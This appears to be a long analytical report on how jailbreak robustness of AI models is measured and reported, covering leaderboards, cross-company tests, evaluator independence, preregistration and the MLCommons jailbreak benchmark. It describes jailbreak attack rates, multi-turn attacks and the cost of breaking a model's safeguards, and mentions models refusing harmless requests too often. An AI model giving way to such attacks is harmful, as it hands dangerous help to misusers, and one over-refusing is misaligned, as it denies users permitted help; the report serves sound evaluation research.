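These rates measure something very different from FAR.AI's count of hundreds of universal jailbreaks. Gray Swan averages over all attempts, including weak ones, while FAR.AI looks for the few attacks that nearly always work. A model could have a low average break rate even if a handful of attacks defeated it completely.

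Allowing only a single attempt also makes every model look safer than it is, because real attackers try again. If attempts on GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded independently, ten attempts would raise its biological break rate from 2.9% to about 25%.

Gray Swan gets many of its attacks from public competitions, in which people attack models without knowing which ones they are, so they can't try harder against a company they dislike. New attacks also keep coming in, which gives developers less opportunity to prepare for a fixed set. In a November 2026 competition with 24 models, the share of attempts that broke a model ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

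Even this board has gaps, with the tracker listing 16 results for GPT-6.2 Astra, nine for GPT-6.2 Sol and eight for Gemini 4 Neon. Some benchmarks may not suit every model, or Gray Swan may not have run them all yet. Averaging each model's results would still mean comparing different sets of tests, which is also a problem when comparing developers' own system cards.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

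*Jailbreak or drug lab?*, an article from the German technology news site heise, describes how OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in June and July 2025 and then published their reports at the same time. The tests covered GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini from OpenAI, and Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic. Each company also tested its own models for comparison. The developers switched off some safeguards so they wouldn't interfere with the tests, which means the results apply to the models rather than the products people use.

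OpenAI tested jailbreak resistance with StrongREJECT v2, a version of the benchmark that it later used for GPT-5.2. OpenAI's models did better on it than the Claude models, and o3 and o4-mini were the most resistant. The Claude models did particularly well on another OpenAI test, which checked whether a model protects passwords and other secrets.

Scoring errors could account for some of OpenAI's lead in the jailbreak test. On the original StrongREJECT, o1's lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 6 or 7 points larger when scored by the automated judge than when scored by human raters. Errors of that size in the 2025 exchange could make two equally robust models appear 6 or 7 points apart.

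Anthropic used a different method and tested, among other things, whether the models would cooperate with harmful requests. It found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 "more permissive than we would expect". OpenAI's o3 was less willing to help with misuse than any other model tested, including Anthropic's own, but it also refused too many harmless requests.

o3 outperformed both Claude models in each company's test. Anthropic had no commercial reason to want this result, so its test is better evidence of o3's resistance than OpenAI's own. The two tests support the same ranking but can't confirm the size of o3's lead, because the companies designed them too differently for their scores to be combined.

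### Comparing the boards with each other and with developers

The ideal check would compare how FAR.AI and Gray Swan rank the same models. Gray Swan's November results cover successors of the models on FAR.AI's July board, so only the developers can be compared. OpenAI ranks ahead of Google on both boards, which is reassuring but weak evidence, since two boards that ranked the companies at random would agree half the time.

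The boards give different results for biology. It was the safest of FAR.AI's five domains, with no universal jailbreaks from the random attacks, but on Gray Swan's board it has a higher break rate than chemistry for all three models. The boards used different models and requests, which could explain the difference. FAR.AI's judge also missed a third of the successful biology attacks and 19% of the successful chemistry attacks, which would make biology look safer relative to chemistry.

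#### GPT-5.6 Sol in two tests

One model allows a more direct comparison between a developer's result and an outside one. On OpenAI's static jailbreak test, GPT-5.6 Sol refused fewer attacks than GPT-6 Astra, while FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for it. At first sight, the outside test is more flattering than OpenAI's own. But the conditions differed in almost every respect:

| | OpenAI's test | FAR.AI's test |
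|---|---|---|
| Version of GPT-5.6 Sol | July or August version | July version |
| Safeguards | Without the filters of the public product | Whatever OpenAI applied to its public API |
| Source of the attacks | Attacker models trying to defeat earlier GPT models | Combinations of known techniques, not aimed at any one model |
| Topics | Biology, violence, cybersecurity | Weapons of mass destruction, explosives, cyberattacks |
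| What counts against the model | Every attack it doesn't refuse | Only attacks that work on 75% of a domain |

The difference in version could make Sol look better or worse in FAR.AI's test, but each of the other differences would probably make it look better. The two results are therefore compatible. They would contradict each other only if FAR.AI had found Sol easy to break under these easier conditions.

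The comparison is even less exact for Claude Fable 5. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in cybersecurity, which is consistent with Anthropic's claim a month earlier that its safeguards there were extremely difficult to break. But this is a fairly easy test of that claim, because an attack that extracted a single truly dangerous answer could be evidence against it without being included in FAR.AI's count of universal jailbreaks.

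Two outside organizations, SecureBio and Gray Swan, tested GPT-6.2 Astra on biology. With its production safeguards on, the model refused all of SecureBio's direct requests. Gray Swan used jailbreaks and measured a 2.9% break rate. The results are compatible because direct requests don't test resistance to jailbreaks, but a developer that wanted to advertise a perfect score could quote only SecureBio's result.

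### The testers' own choices and interests

An independent tester doesn't gain from making a particular model look safe, but may gain from a striking result. FAR.AI's announcement says that an attacker could break Grok's cyber safeguards for $24, but the formula in the full report gives $206. The announcement also says that a $58 attack on Grok extracted harmful information "across every domain we tested", although the report found no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology, even among the hand-picked attacks. FAR.AI didn't hide the less dramatic results, since they are in the full report, but people who read only the announcement see a selection, as they would in a developer's press release.

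FAR.AI also rechecked its judge's accuracy in a way that could only raise the measured figure. The judge at first agreed with human labels on 86% of the 600 responses. FAR.AI then had the 84 disagreements relabeled by reviewers who couldn't see the earlier verdicts, and agreement rose to 89%. Some of the original labels were surely wrong, but relabeling only the disagreements misses cases where the judge and the person made the same mistake.

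The choice of models matters too. FAR.AI reported in *Security Stress Test* (May 2026) that attackers with little skill could get past the safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro 98–100% of the time in every domain it tested. The July leaderboard leaves that model out because FAR.AI limited it to four leading developers whose models are available only through their own services. Comparing similar models is reasonable, but the announcement is subtitled "Frontier AI Is Only as Safe as Its Weakest Model", and readers would take Grok for the weakest when FAR.AI had already tested a model that was probably weaker.

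A more familiar worry is that financial ties could bias evaluators. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported for NPR that OpenAI and Anthropic were expanding their work with outside evaluators while questions remained about the field's independence. More than 100 researchers and others signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about evaluators who work inside AI companies. It asks that AI companies neither own nor govern these evaluators, that the two have no other significant business together, and that payment never depend on the findings. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets a similar rule that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in a company they evaluate. Anthropic still decides which evaluators to let in, so the rule doesn't prevent it from favoring sympathetic ones.

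The letter's conditions are a reasonable standard for judging public leaderboards, though they weren't written for them. FAR.AI describes itself as an independent nonprofit. The acknowledgments in its report thank two companies that arranged expert reviews of the requests, and name no funders. Before publication, FAR.AI also sent the AI companies an unredacted copy of the report so that they could correct factual errors. This is a sensible precaution, but it lets the companies dispute the findings before anyone else sees them.

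Gray Swan has closer ties to the companies it ranks. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra includes a prompt-injection test that Gray Swan ran, and OpenAI's models are ahead of Google's in the tracker's newest chemical and biological results. Nothing suggests that this work influenced the results, and the anonymous competitions make favoritism harder. The tracker's changelog also includes a result for a version of Nvidia's Nemotron labeled "Gray Swan Cygnet". If Gray Swan helped build that version, as the label suggests, it is ranking its own work alongside its competitors'. Gray Swan publishes an independence policy, but an evaluator with no products or services to sell would be more convincing.

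Artificial Analysis developed the list of risks behind its Safety Index with Nvidia and Microsoft, with support from more than 20 other organizations. Several of them develop models, and the partners helped identify which harms the first version should cover. A company could have steered the index toward harms that its models already refuse, though the chosen harms are obvious enough that an outsider might well have picked the same ones. The supporters also include Gray Swan and Scale AI, which created one of the index's components. If the Safety Index and Gray Swan's tracker agree about a model, that is slightly weaker evidence than agreement between two unconnected testers.

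## Evidence on preregistration

Outsiders can rarely tell how many tests a developer ran, how many ineffective defenses went unpublished, or whether a team would have kept its judge after a worse result. With preregistration, researchers publish or deposit a time-stamped plan before they have results, so others can compare the plan with the results. Many countries legally require it for clinical trials, and psychologists have used it for more than a decade, so there is evidence on how well it works.

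### What the two formats prevent

A preregistration names the tests, the main outcome and the analysis before the results are known. If a team registers five benchmarks and reports two, readers can see that three are missing. They can also see if the team registered one judge and switched to another after a bad result. Preregistration therefore also addresses the "garden of forking paths", the problem of researchers choosing their analysis after seeing the data, which correcting for the number of trials can't fix.

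However, researchers can register a study and never publish it. *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research* cites a finding that 98% of positive antidepressant trials are published, compared with 48% of negative ones. Outsiders can use a registry to count the unpublished studies, but they can't learn the results from it.

A registered report also deals with publication bias. Reviewers assess the plan before the researchers collect any data, and the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the results, provided the researchers follow the plan. *Practical routes to preregistration* reports that more than 300 journals have adopted the format since *Cortex* launched it in 2013. If journals accepted plans from twenty teams with useless defenses, readers would see all twenty results instead of only the one that looked best by chance.

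Neither preregistration nor a registered report stops a team from choosing an easy test in advance. A developer could register a budget of one response and a benchmark on which its models usually do well, then follow the plan. Reviewers of a registered report might object, but a plain preregistration doesn't require anyone's approval.

### Heart trials before and after registration

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for cardiovascular disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their primary outcome, the main result a trial is designed to measure. Of the 25 published later, 2 (8%) did. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the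 earlier ones.

Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. If their researchers had been able to present that measure as the main result, between 48% and 56% of the later trials would have looked positive, about the same as before 2000. This is the study's best evidence that registration made the difference.

However, Kaplan and Irvin state that their design doesn't allow causal conclusions. Registration began for all the trials at about the same time, so its effect can't be separated from that of other changes around 2000. They mention that ordinary heart care had improved, which left less room for a new treatment to help, and that the institute had become more involved in running trials.

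The earlier and later trials also measured different outcomes. By a rough count from the paper's tables, the primary outcome was an intermediate sign, such as blood pressure or artery width, in 16 of the 30 earlier trials and 4 of the 25 later ones. A drug can improve such signs without preventing illness. But this difference can't explain the whole decline, because among trials that measured illness or death directly, the share showing a benefit fell from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21.

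A stronger design would randomly require some trials to register and compare them with unregistered trials from the same years. A before-and-after comparison would be even harder to interpret for jailbreak papers, because models and attacks change within months.

### Outcomes switched after registration

Researchers don't always report the outcomes they planned to report. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published during six weeks in late 2015. In 58 (87%), the reported outcomes differed from the planned ones without an explanation. The papers correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also included 365 new outcomes without saying they were new.

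The 87% figure overstates the problem, because one missing secondary outcome was enough for a trial to count. Thirteen trials (19%) left out a planned primary outcome. Changing an outcome also doesn't always make the treatment look better. Goldacre and colleagues cite an earlier review in which a median of 31% of trials had a discrepancy in a primary outcome. Among the trials where researchers could check the direction of the change, it favored significant results in about half.

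Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials. The journals published 23, and two of the five rejected every letter, although all five had endorsed guidelines that require authors to declare such changes. Checking one trial took one to seven hours. Registration therefore needs someone with the time to compare plans with papers and a publisher willing to correct the record, but developers publish their own system cards.

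Even in medicine, many published trials were not registered. *Registration of published randomized trials*, a 2018 review, estimates that the registered share rose from 25% in 2005 to 52% in 2015.

### Comparisons in psychology and economics

The largest differences come from registered reports. *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021) compared 71 of them with a random sample of 152 ordinary psychology papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports. Part of the gap may come from the kind of study people submit, since guaranteed publication is most attractive to researchers who suspect that an effect doesn't exist.

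The evidence for preregistration without a registered report is weaker. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) matched 193 preregistered studies with 193 unregistered ones on similar topics from the same year, excluding registered reports. The average share of positive results was 69% in the preregistered studies and 68% in the unregistered ones. Two earlier comparisons found fewer positive results among preregistered studies, but both included registered reports.

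This null result is imprecise, with a 99% confidence interval that runs from a drop of about 13 percentage points in the share of positive results to a rise of 11. The preregistered studies also had larger samples, with a median of 216 participants compared with 116 for the other studies. Larger samples detect more real effects, which could hide a drop in false positives, although adjusting for sample size didn't change the result. The researchers also chose whether to preregister, so the two groups of studies may have differed in other ways.

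In *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) analyzed 15,992 test statistics from economics experiments in 15 leading journals. They found that registrations often lack enough detail to constrain the researchers, which suggests why registration alone may do little. In an earlier version of the paper, they reported no meaningful difference in signs of selective analysis between registered and unregistered studies. Registered studies with a complete analysis plan did show significantly fewer signs. By that standard, a jailbreak registration containing only "we will test on HarmBench" would be of little use, because it leaves the judge, the attacks and the budget open.

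### Preregistration in machine learning

After a small trial in computer vision in 2019, the machine learning conference NeurIPS hosted preregistration workshops in 2020 and 2021. The organizers of the 2020 workshop argued in *The pre-registration experiment* that rewarding only positive results leads groups to repeat each other's unpublished failures. Under the 2021 proposal, *The pre-registration workshop*, reviewers would judge a paper's arguments and experimental design before any results existed. The workshops were meant to show that the format is workable, and they are too small to show whether it changes what researchers report.

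Preregistration has not become standard in AI research. *Reproducibility* (2025) notes that publication venues don't require it and argues that they should. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) makes the case that preregistration is less urgent in fields such as NLP, where replication is easy and false positives are rarer. Jailbreak tests are often easy to rerun, but rerunning a benchmark that was chosen for its favorable result mostly reproduces that result. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) makes a similar point about sharing code, which lets others repeat the published analysis but doesn't reveal which alternatives the researchers tried first.

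Several recent proposals concern tests of AI systems:

- *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, asks developers to state which results would have changed their conclusion. For full credit, they must also state whether they registered this in advance, publicly or with a credible third party.
- Carro, Burnell and colleagues, in *PREP-Eval*, divide an evaluation into six phases. Evaluators register the plan after the third and explain any departures in the final report.
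- *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calls for evaluators to register the harm categories, the sampling strategy, the failure rate that the test should be able to detect, and the criteria for a decision, all before a developer decides whether to deploy the model.

Private registration suits developers who can't publish dangerous test material, but a developer could deposit several plans and later reveal only the one that matches its best results. To prevent this, whoever holds the plans would have to disclose how many that developer deposited.

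Adoption of preregistration appears to be close to zero. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a reporting format for AI tests, has a field for it. *PRML tamper evident pre commitment for AI evaluation claims*, a funding pitch for a registration tool, reports that this field was filled in for 0.0% of 635 benchmarks. A low figure helps the pitch's case for funding, and an empty field may only mean that nobody recorded a registration.

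### A sample registration for a jailbreak defense

Suppose a team has built a filter for an open model and wants to show that it stops jailbreaks without blocking harmless requests. It could register the following plan:

| Item | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Main claim | The filter lowers the attack success rate (ASR) by at least 10 points on every benchmark and raises over-refusal by no more than 3 points. |
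| Earlier tests | The team tried 14 versions of the filter on HarmBench's 100 development requests. It has no results on the requests below. |
| Benchmarks | HarmBench's 410 test requests, all 313 in StrongREJECT and the 100 harmful ones in JailbreakBench. The team will report each benchmark separately and in full. |
| Target | One exact version of the model, with its standing instructions, temperature and length limit. The team will test it with and without the filter. |
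| Attack settings | The unchanged requests, five published attacks with every setting listed, and one attack that outsiders tailor to the filter. The team will report the ASR for each setting and the share of requests on which any setting succeeds. |
| Response budget | 50 responses per request for each attack setting. The main claim uses the highest ASR at that budget, and the team will also publish the ASR for every budget from 1 to 50. |
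| Judge | One exact version of a judge model with StrongREJECT's instructions and a cut-off of 0.5. To measure its errors, people will label 300 random responses without knowing whether the filter was on. |
| Missing verdicts | If the judge gives no verdict, the team will ask it once more, and then a person will decide. |
| Over-refusal test | The 250 harmless prompts in XSTest and the 100 in JailbreakBench, with and without the filter. People will count the refusals. |
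| Stopping rule | Testing ends when every request has its 50 responses for each setting. Nobody calculates an ASR before then. If testing ends early, the team will publish what it has. |
| Departures | A public log will give the date and reason for each change and state whether the team had already seen results. Where possible, the paper will also report the original analysis. |
| Publication | The team will publish all results within six months, whatever they show. |

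Several items follow Nguyen and colleagues, who recommend an explicit definition of success, matched response budgets and validated judges. The item on earlier tests comes from Vaccaro's template, in which researchers report how many prompts and models they tried before registering.

The rule on missing verdicts can change the ASR considerably. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a study of jailbreak defenses, the judge model sometimes refused to grade a response, mostly when the attack had succeeded. Counting those cases as safe would have lowered each defense's ASR by 7 to 9 points. A team that set the rule after seeing its results could choose the one that gave the ASR it preferred.

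The plan's main weakness is the amount of testing it requires, about 576,000 responses even with one setting per attack. A small team could cut this to about 115,000 by reducing the budget from 50 responses to 10. This change is legitimate if the team makes it before seeing results, but the ASR would then be less informative about persistent attackers.

### Private tests before registration

A developer could run ten benchmarks in secret, register the one with the lowest attack success rate, and then run it again as if for the first time. Vaccaro would require researchers to disclose their earlier tests and confirm that they haven't started collecting data. They can still lie, but a false statement on record is riskier than silence. Carro and colleagues add that outside reviewers can ask for changes to the plan. The developer's existing results may then no longer fit it.

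*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes a safeguard that depends less on honesty. Researchers register their procedure now and run it on the first eligible model released afterwards, which they can't have tested in advance. The team tried this on tasks with no real effect to find. In one task, language models compared 100 pairs of daily food logs, and a setup counted as manipulated if it favored the second day at least 53% of the time. The false effect disappeared with the next model in 32 of the 44 such cases (73%), and in 17 of 23 cases (74%) in a second task.

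Most of the "manipulated" results in the food task were probably luck. About a quarter of all valid results reached 53%, and 27% of the manipulated setups reached it again with the next model, so they did hardly better than a setup picked at random. Only two of the 44 reached 59%, the threshold Thomas and colleagues give for statistical significance. The experiment is good evidence that the protocol removes lucky results, but weaker evidence that it would stop someone who deliberately tuned a test for a strong effect.

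Defense authors could use this method by registering a filter and testing it on the next open model released. In the study, the average wait for an eligible model was about two weeks. A developer testing its own model can't wait for a different one, but it could have outsiders write new requests after it registers.

Testing on new requests would remove only the part of the advantage that came from luck. In the earlier example with ten benchmarks, a developer that had secretly picked the best one would still keep about 11 of the 14 points. Removing the rest would require an outside rule about which benchmarks to run, such as a mandatory test list.

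### Attacks that change during the study

New jailbreaks may appear while a team is still testing, so a plan that ignores them could be out of date by publication. Vaccaro's template allows staged designs, in which researchers register in advance how they will decide on later steps. The team with the filter could promise to add every attack that outsiders publish with working code before testing ends, as long as the attack succeeds on at least half of a fixed set of requests when the filter is off. It would report these attacks separately from the original ones. Without such a rule, the team could add only the new attacks that its filter stops.

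A team can't foresee every change to its plan, but it can disclose the changes it makes. Goldacre and colleagues counted openly declared changes as correct reporting, and they declared two outcomes they had added to their own study. In AI research, *Frontier Lag* (2026), a preregistered audit of AI evaluation papers, lists its departures from the plan. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026) has a log of 147 amendments. Few readers will read a log that long, so it helps that the paper also mentions changes affecting a hypothesis where they matter.

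### Exploratory red teaming

Red teamers search for weaknesses and follow up whatever looks promising, so a fixed list of attacks would defeat the purpose. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol is poorly suited to purely exploratory work and to very short deadlines. The second limitation could also be a problem just before a model's release.

A developer can still register how many people will attack the model, for how many hours, and with which safeguards on. It can also define a critical jailbreak in advance and promise to publish the number found. Readers could then tell whether "no critical jailbreak found" followed 20 hours of work or 2,000. If the red team discovers a promising attack, the developer can register a second test that keeps the attack's settings unchanged and measures its success rate on new requests.

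Others can check that a critical jailbreak works, so it is convincing without preregistration, however many failed attempts came before it. But when a developer claims that nobody found one, readers have to trust that the developer would have reported a success.

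## Evidence on required benchmark sets

With a required benchmark set, a law, standard or publication venue would oblige every developer to run the same tests and publish the results, whereas preregistration lets developers choose their own tests. The voluntary jailbreak benchmark that MLCommons released in October 2026 is a useful test case.

### How the MLCommons benchmark works

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* covers eight open-weight models, three with up to 31 billion parameters and five larger ones. The researchers took the most downloaded models that met fixed criteria, with at most one per company in each size class, so they had little freedom to choose models that suited a conclusion.

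The researchers sent each model 264 harmful requests, 24 in each of eleven categories that range from weapons to defamation. They also sent versions of the requests rewritten with jailbreak attacks. They built twelve attacks but scored only eleven, because they found a problem with how their judge handled the twelfth.

The judge is a group of language models that rates whether a response treats the harmful act as acceptable and whether it gives usable help. To choose and calibrate it, the researchers had people label 859 responses. Nine people labeled the first 40 and mostly agreed on which were unsafe, and one person labeled the rest.

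The main result is the Resilience Gap, the increase in unsafe responses when the same requests come with a jailbreak:

$$\text{Resilience Gap} = \text{unsafe rate under attack} - \text{unsafe rate without attack}$$

Across all models, the unsafe rate rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a gap of 7.57 percentage points.

The three small models had an average gap of about 21 points. The five larger ones must therefore have averaged about zero, so nearly all of the overall gap comes from the small models. The plan was to test five models in each size class, but two small ones were lost when the hosting service changed its offering. With all ten models and the same class averages, the overall gap would have been about 10 points.

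Three of the larger models (Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6) had negative gaps, meaning they gave fewer unsafe responses under attack. They may be robust, but they may also have failed to understand the disguised requests, or the judge may have failed to understand their answers. They may also refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, even if the content is harmless. The benchmark can't detect such over-refusal because it contains only harmful requests.

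The absolute rates are hard to interpret. The researchers tried about 12,000 requests on 12 models and kept those that drew an unsafe response from at least two. They then prioritized the requests that the most models had handled safely, so a request that drew unsafe responses from exactly two models (17%) would rank highest. The 11% baseline therefore partly reflects this selection and doesn't estimate how often models comply with harmful requests in general.

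The judge's published error rates also don't fit the benchmark results. In the human-labeled set, the judge wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe responses. At that rate, it would have flagged at least 37.9% of all benchmark responses as unsafe, twice the rate it measured under attack. The labeled responses were probably harder to judge than typical ones, so readers can't use these error rates to correct the published figures.

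### Why version 1.0 can't be compared with version 0.5

Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, introduced the Resilience Gap with version 0.5 of the benchmark. The average gap for text models was 19.8 points. A company could truthfully announce that the gap on an industry benchmark had fallen by more than half in a year, but the two versions differ in almost every respect:

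| | Version 0.5 | Version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems tested | 39, unnamed | 8, named |
| Requests | 1,200 in twelve categories | 264 in eleven categories |
| Systems that did better under attack | 0 | 3 |
| Average gap | 19.8 points | 7.57 points |

MLCommons reports the number of systems in *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* and the number of requests in its description of the method. The attacks and the judge also changed.

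The small models in version 1.0 had almost the same average gap as all the systems in version 0.5. This suggests that the larger models caused the drop, though the match could be a coincidence. MLCommons could check by running version 1.0 on some of the systems from version 0.5. Outsiders can't, because they don't know which systems those were or which attacks version 1.0 uses. Version 1.1 will have a new judge, more attacks and requests from a different set, so the cause of any change in the gap will again be unclear unless MLCommons tests some models on both versions.

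### Choices that remain inside a common set

Developers who run the same test can choose which result to advertise. Suppose attacks raise system A's unsafe rate from 20% to 22% and system B's from 1% to 6%. A's developer can advertise the smaller increase, while B's can advertise the lower rate under attack. MLCommons also grades systems, which gives developers another result to advertise. In version 0.5, a rate below 7.7% earned "Very Good" and one between 7.7% and 23.1% earned "Good".

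| Measure | System A | System B | Which looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate (ASR) | 22% | 6% | B |
| Resilience Gap | 2 points | 5 points | A |
| Change in grade | None | None | Neither |

A hospital would be much safer with B, but A's developer could call A more resilient. B's developer could say that attacks didn't affect B's grade, even though they made B give six times as many unsafe responses.

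The same conflict occurs in the real results. For requests about violent crime, the unsafe rate rose from 1.56% (three of 192 responses) to 16.67% under attack. This was the largest gap of any category, but the rate under attack was the third lowest. Intellectual property had the highest rate under attack and a middling gap.

A developer could even shrink its gap by making its model less safe. If B's developer loosened the model's refusals so that it gave unsafe responses to 5% of plain requests, the gap would shrink from 5 points to 1, although the model would resist no more attacks than before. Goel and colleagues suggest that companies set a maximum gap for each type of harm before releasing a model. Such a limit makes sense only together with a limit on the unsafe rate under attack.

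The organization that designs the set also affects the result by choosing which attacks to include. In version 1.0, the two most effective types of attack had average success rates of 35.7% and 32.8%, while four others had rates between 12.0% and 14.9%. A benchmark with only those four would have made jailbreaks seem much less effective.

Each category of harm also counts equally, so if a model's unsafe rate for weapons requests rose from 0% to 50%, its overall rate would rise by only 4.5 points. Readers couldn't see the cause, because MLCommons doesn't publish each model's results by category, though these may matter most to users. It has a good reason to withhold them, since a single response changes a model's baseline rate in a category by 4 points and the judge makes many mistakes.

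#### Taking part and practicing

Developers can opt out of some benchmarks. On one results page for its general safety benchmark, MLCommons grades three systems and names three others, from xAI, Tencent and Nvidia, that met the criteria but were left out because their developers prohibited testing or asked to be excluded. Naming them at least lets readers see which systems are missing.

No developer opted out of the jailbreak benchmark, but all eight models tested have open weights, and their developers could have declined only if a license prohibited benchmarking. MLCommons postponed tests of closed models, partly because their terms of service may forbid attacks. A voluntary benchmark can't solve this problem on its own, but a legal requirement would.

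Developers can also practice for the general safety benchmark. MLCommons' *Technical Users* describes an online practice test that uses about half of the full prompt set and very closely approximates the official result. MLCommons says the practice test uses the same private judge as the official one, and developers can't publish the results under the MLCommons name. Under MLCommons' rules, any change to a model's temperature or standing instructions creates a new system. A developer could therefore try 20 configurations in private and submit the best one, much as companies did with model variants on Chatbot Arena. MLCommons plans to offer jailbreak testing as a service, and it could prevent this kind of selection there by publishing how many practice runs each developer made.

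### What current rules require

The European Union has the most detailed rules. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out how developers can meet the safety obligations of the EU's AI Act. The code is voluntary, as its drafters stress in a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, and the European Commission says that the safety chapter concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models. Developers that sign the code promise, among other things, to:

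- use safeguards that are sufficiently robust against jailbreaks, and test them under attack
- report all test results "relevant to understanding the systemic risks" to the EU's AI Office, and explain how they ran and scored the tests
- compare the risks with safeguards in place to those of the model at its full capability
- include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test
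- let qualified outside evaluators test the model too, with some exceptions.

None of these provisions names a jailbreak benchmark. The duty to report all relevant results is still the strongest rule against selective reporting in the documents discussed here, because it covers unfavorable results that the developer would prefer to omit. However, the developer decides which tests to run and, at least initially, which results are relevant.

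Five samples are too few to confirm a success rate. If 5% of attacks succeed, five random responses have a 77% chance of including no success. The AI Office can ask for more samples, so the rule could work if the office has the staff to check them. However, the developer sends its report to the office, so the report doesn't directly help a hospital choosing between models.

One exception to the outside evaluation requirement gives developers a new reason to choose benchmarks selectively. A developer can skip outside evaluation if its new model is about as safe as an earlier one. To qualify, the new model must, among other things, score no higher than the earlier one on relevant capability benchmarks, so the developer would benefit from choosing benchmarks on which the new model shows no improvement.

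California's Senate Bill 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires the most advanced developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, and it extends whistleblower protections, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains that the transparency reports summarize the results of risk assessments and third-party evaluations. Large developers must also describe how they approach industry best practices and send summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments to the state, according to CalMatters.

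These duties again apply to the developer's own tests and don't require any particular jailbreak benchmark. A summary also gives developers more room to select results than the EU's requirement for all relevant results. In its analysis, a California Assembly committee calls the law's approach "very light-touch" and says it relies on transparency.

Other official bodies mostly offer guidance or voluntary tests:

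- NIST (2026), the US government's standards institute, tests AI models on data that developers can't see. This would suit jailbreak testing well, but NIST's *FAQs* list quantum dots, genomics and video events as the first subjects.
- The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) is advice for outside evaluators and others who assess models.
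- The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is voluntary and will contribute to a European standard for baseline security.

The White House also has a framework for voluntary testing of frontier models, but it decided not to publish the updated version, according to the Cato Institute (2026), a think tank that criticizes the decision. Outsiders therefore can't check whether that version names a jailbreak benchmark.

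### Arguments for and against a required set

The main argument for a required set is that developers could no longer choose a benchmark because their model scores well on it. In the earlier example, a developer could lower its published ASR from 30% to about 16% by reporting only the lowest of ten results. With one required benchmark, the expected figure would stay at 30%. A model's result could still easily be 9 points too high or too low, but its developer couldn't choose the direction. Averaging five required benchmarks would reduce the typical error to about 4 points.

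A requirement would also make missing results meaningful. Stanford HAI's safety table is mostly empty, so readers learn almost nothing from one more gap. If everyone had to publish, a regulator could investigate a gap as a violation.

#### Training for the test

The more a score matters, the more reason developers have to train for it. MLCommons describes one of its practice tests as a tool for "iterative in-house alignment" to its safety benchmark. Such training is useful if the benchmark represents real misuse well, but otherwise the score will improve more than the model's safety.

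MLCommons keeps its jailbreak attacks secret to make it harder for developers to train on them. But version 1.0 applied those attacks to requests from a public practice set, so developers could have trained on the plain requests before the test. Version 1.1 will use requests from the private set instead.

#### Obsolescence

A law can keep requiring a test after it stops being useful for comparing models. The Future of Life Institute's *Stanford's HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists the scores of six models on the five HELM Safety tests as of November 2025. All six scored between 0.92 and 1.00 on SimpleSafetyTests, where 1 is the best possible score, but their HarmBench scores ranged from 0.40 for Grok 4 to 0.98 for GPT-5.

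Averaging the five tests reduces that difference from 58 points to 14, because Grok 4 did well on the other four. A saturated test in a required set can therefore do harm if developers can advertise the average. To prevent this, regulators would have to remove such tests or require separate results for each test.

#### Coverage gaps

The MLCommons benchmark uses only single messages and leaves out images, tool-using agents, and attacks that adapt to the model's answers. *Proprietary Problems*, a study by Cisco, which sells AI security products, compared single-message attacks with attacks spread over a conversation for 15 models. The attack success rate was higher in conversations for both Gemini 3 Pro (73.35%, up from 18.10%) and GPT-5.4 (24.68%, up from 2.74%). The two rates differed by more than 15 percentage points for eight models.

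When a model's attack success rate is higher in conversations than in single-message tests, part of the increase may come from giving the attacker more chances. But that can't explain why the rate for one Amazon model, Nova Lite, was almost 35 points lower in conversations. A law that required only single-message tests could therefore make some models look much safer than they are and others less safe. It would also give developers a reason to focus on defending against single-message attacks.

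A broader required set would help, but it would cost more and could still miss new attacks. These limits are a good reason to treat the required set as a minimum and let developers add other tests. They do little to justify dropping the requirement, because developers who choose their own tests also leave gaps, which differ from one company to the next.

#### Secrecy

Keeping a test secret makes it harder to train on but also harder to check. MLCommons withholds the names of its attacks, the rewritten requests and the models that make up its judge. It reserves the full evidence for review by authorized auditors and researchers, but the only such review it has reported so far was by a member organization, which examined how MLCommons had implemented the attacks.

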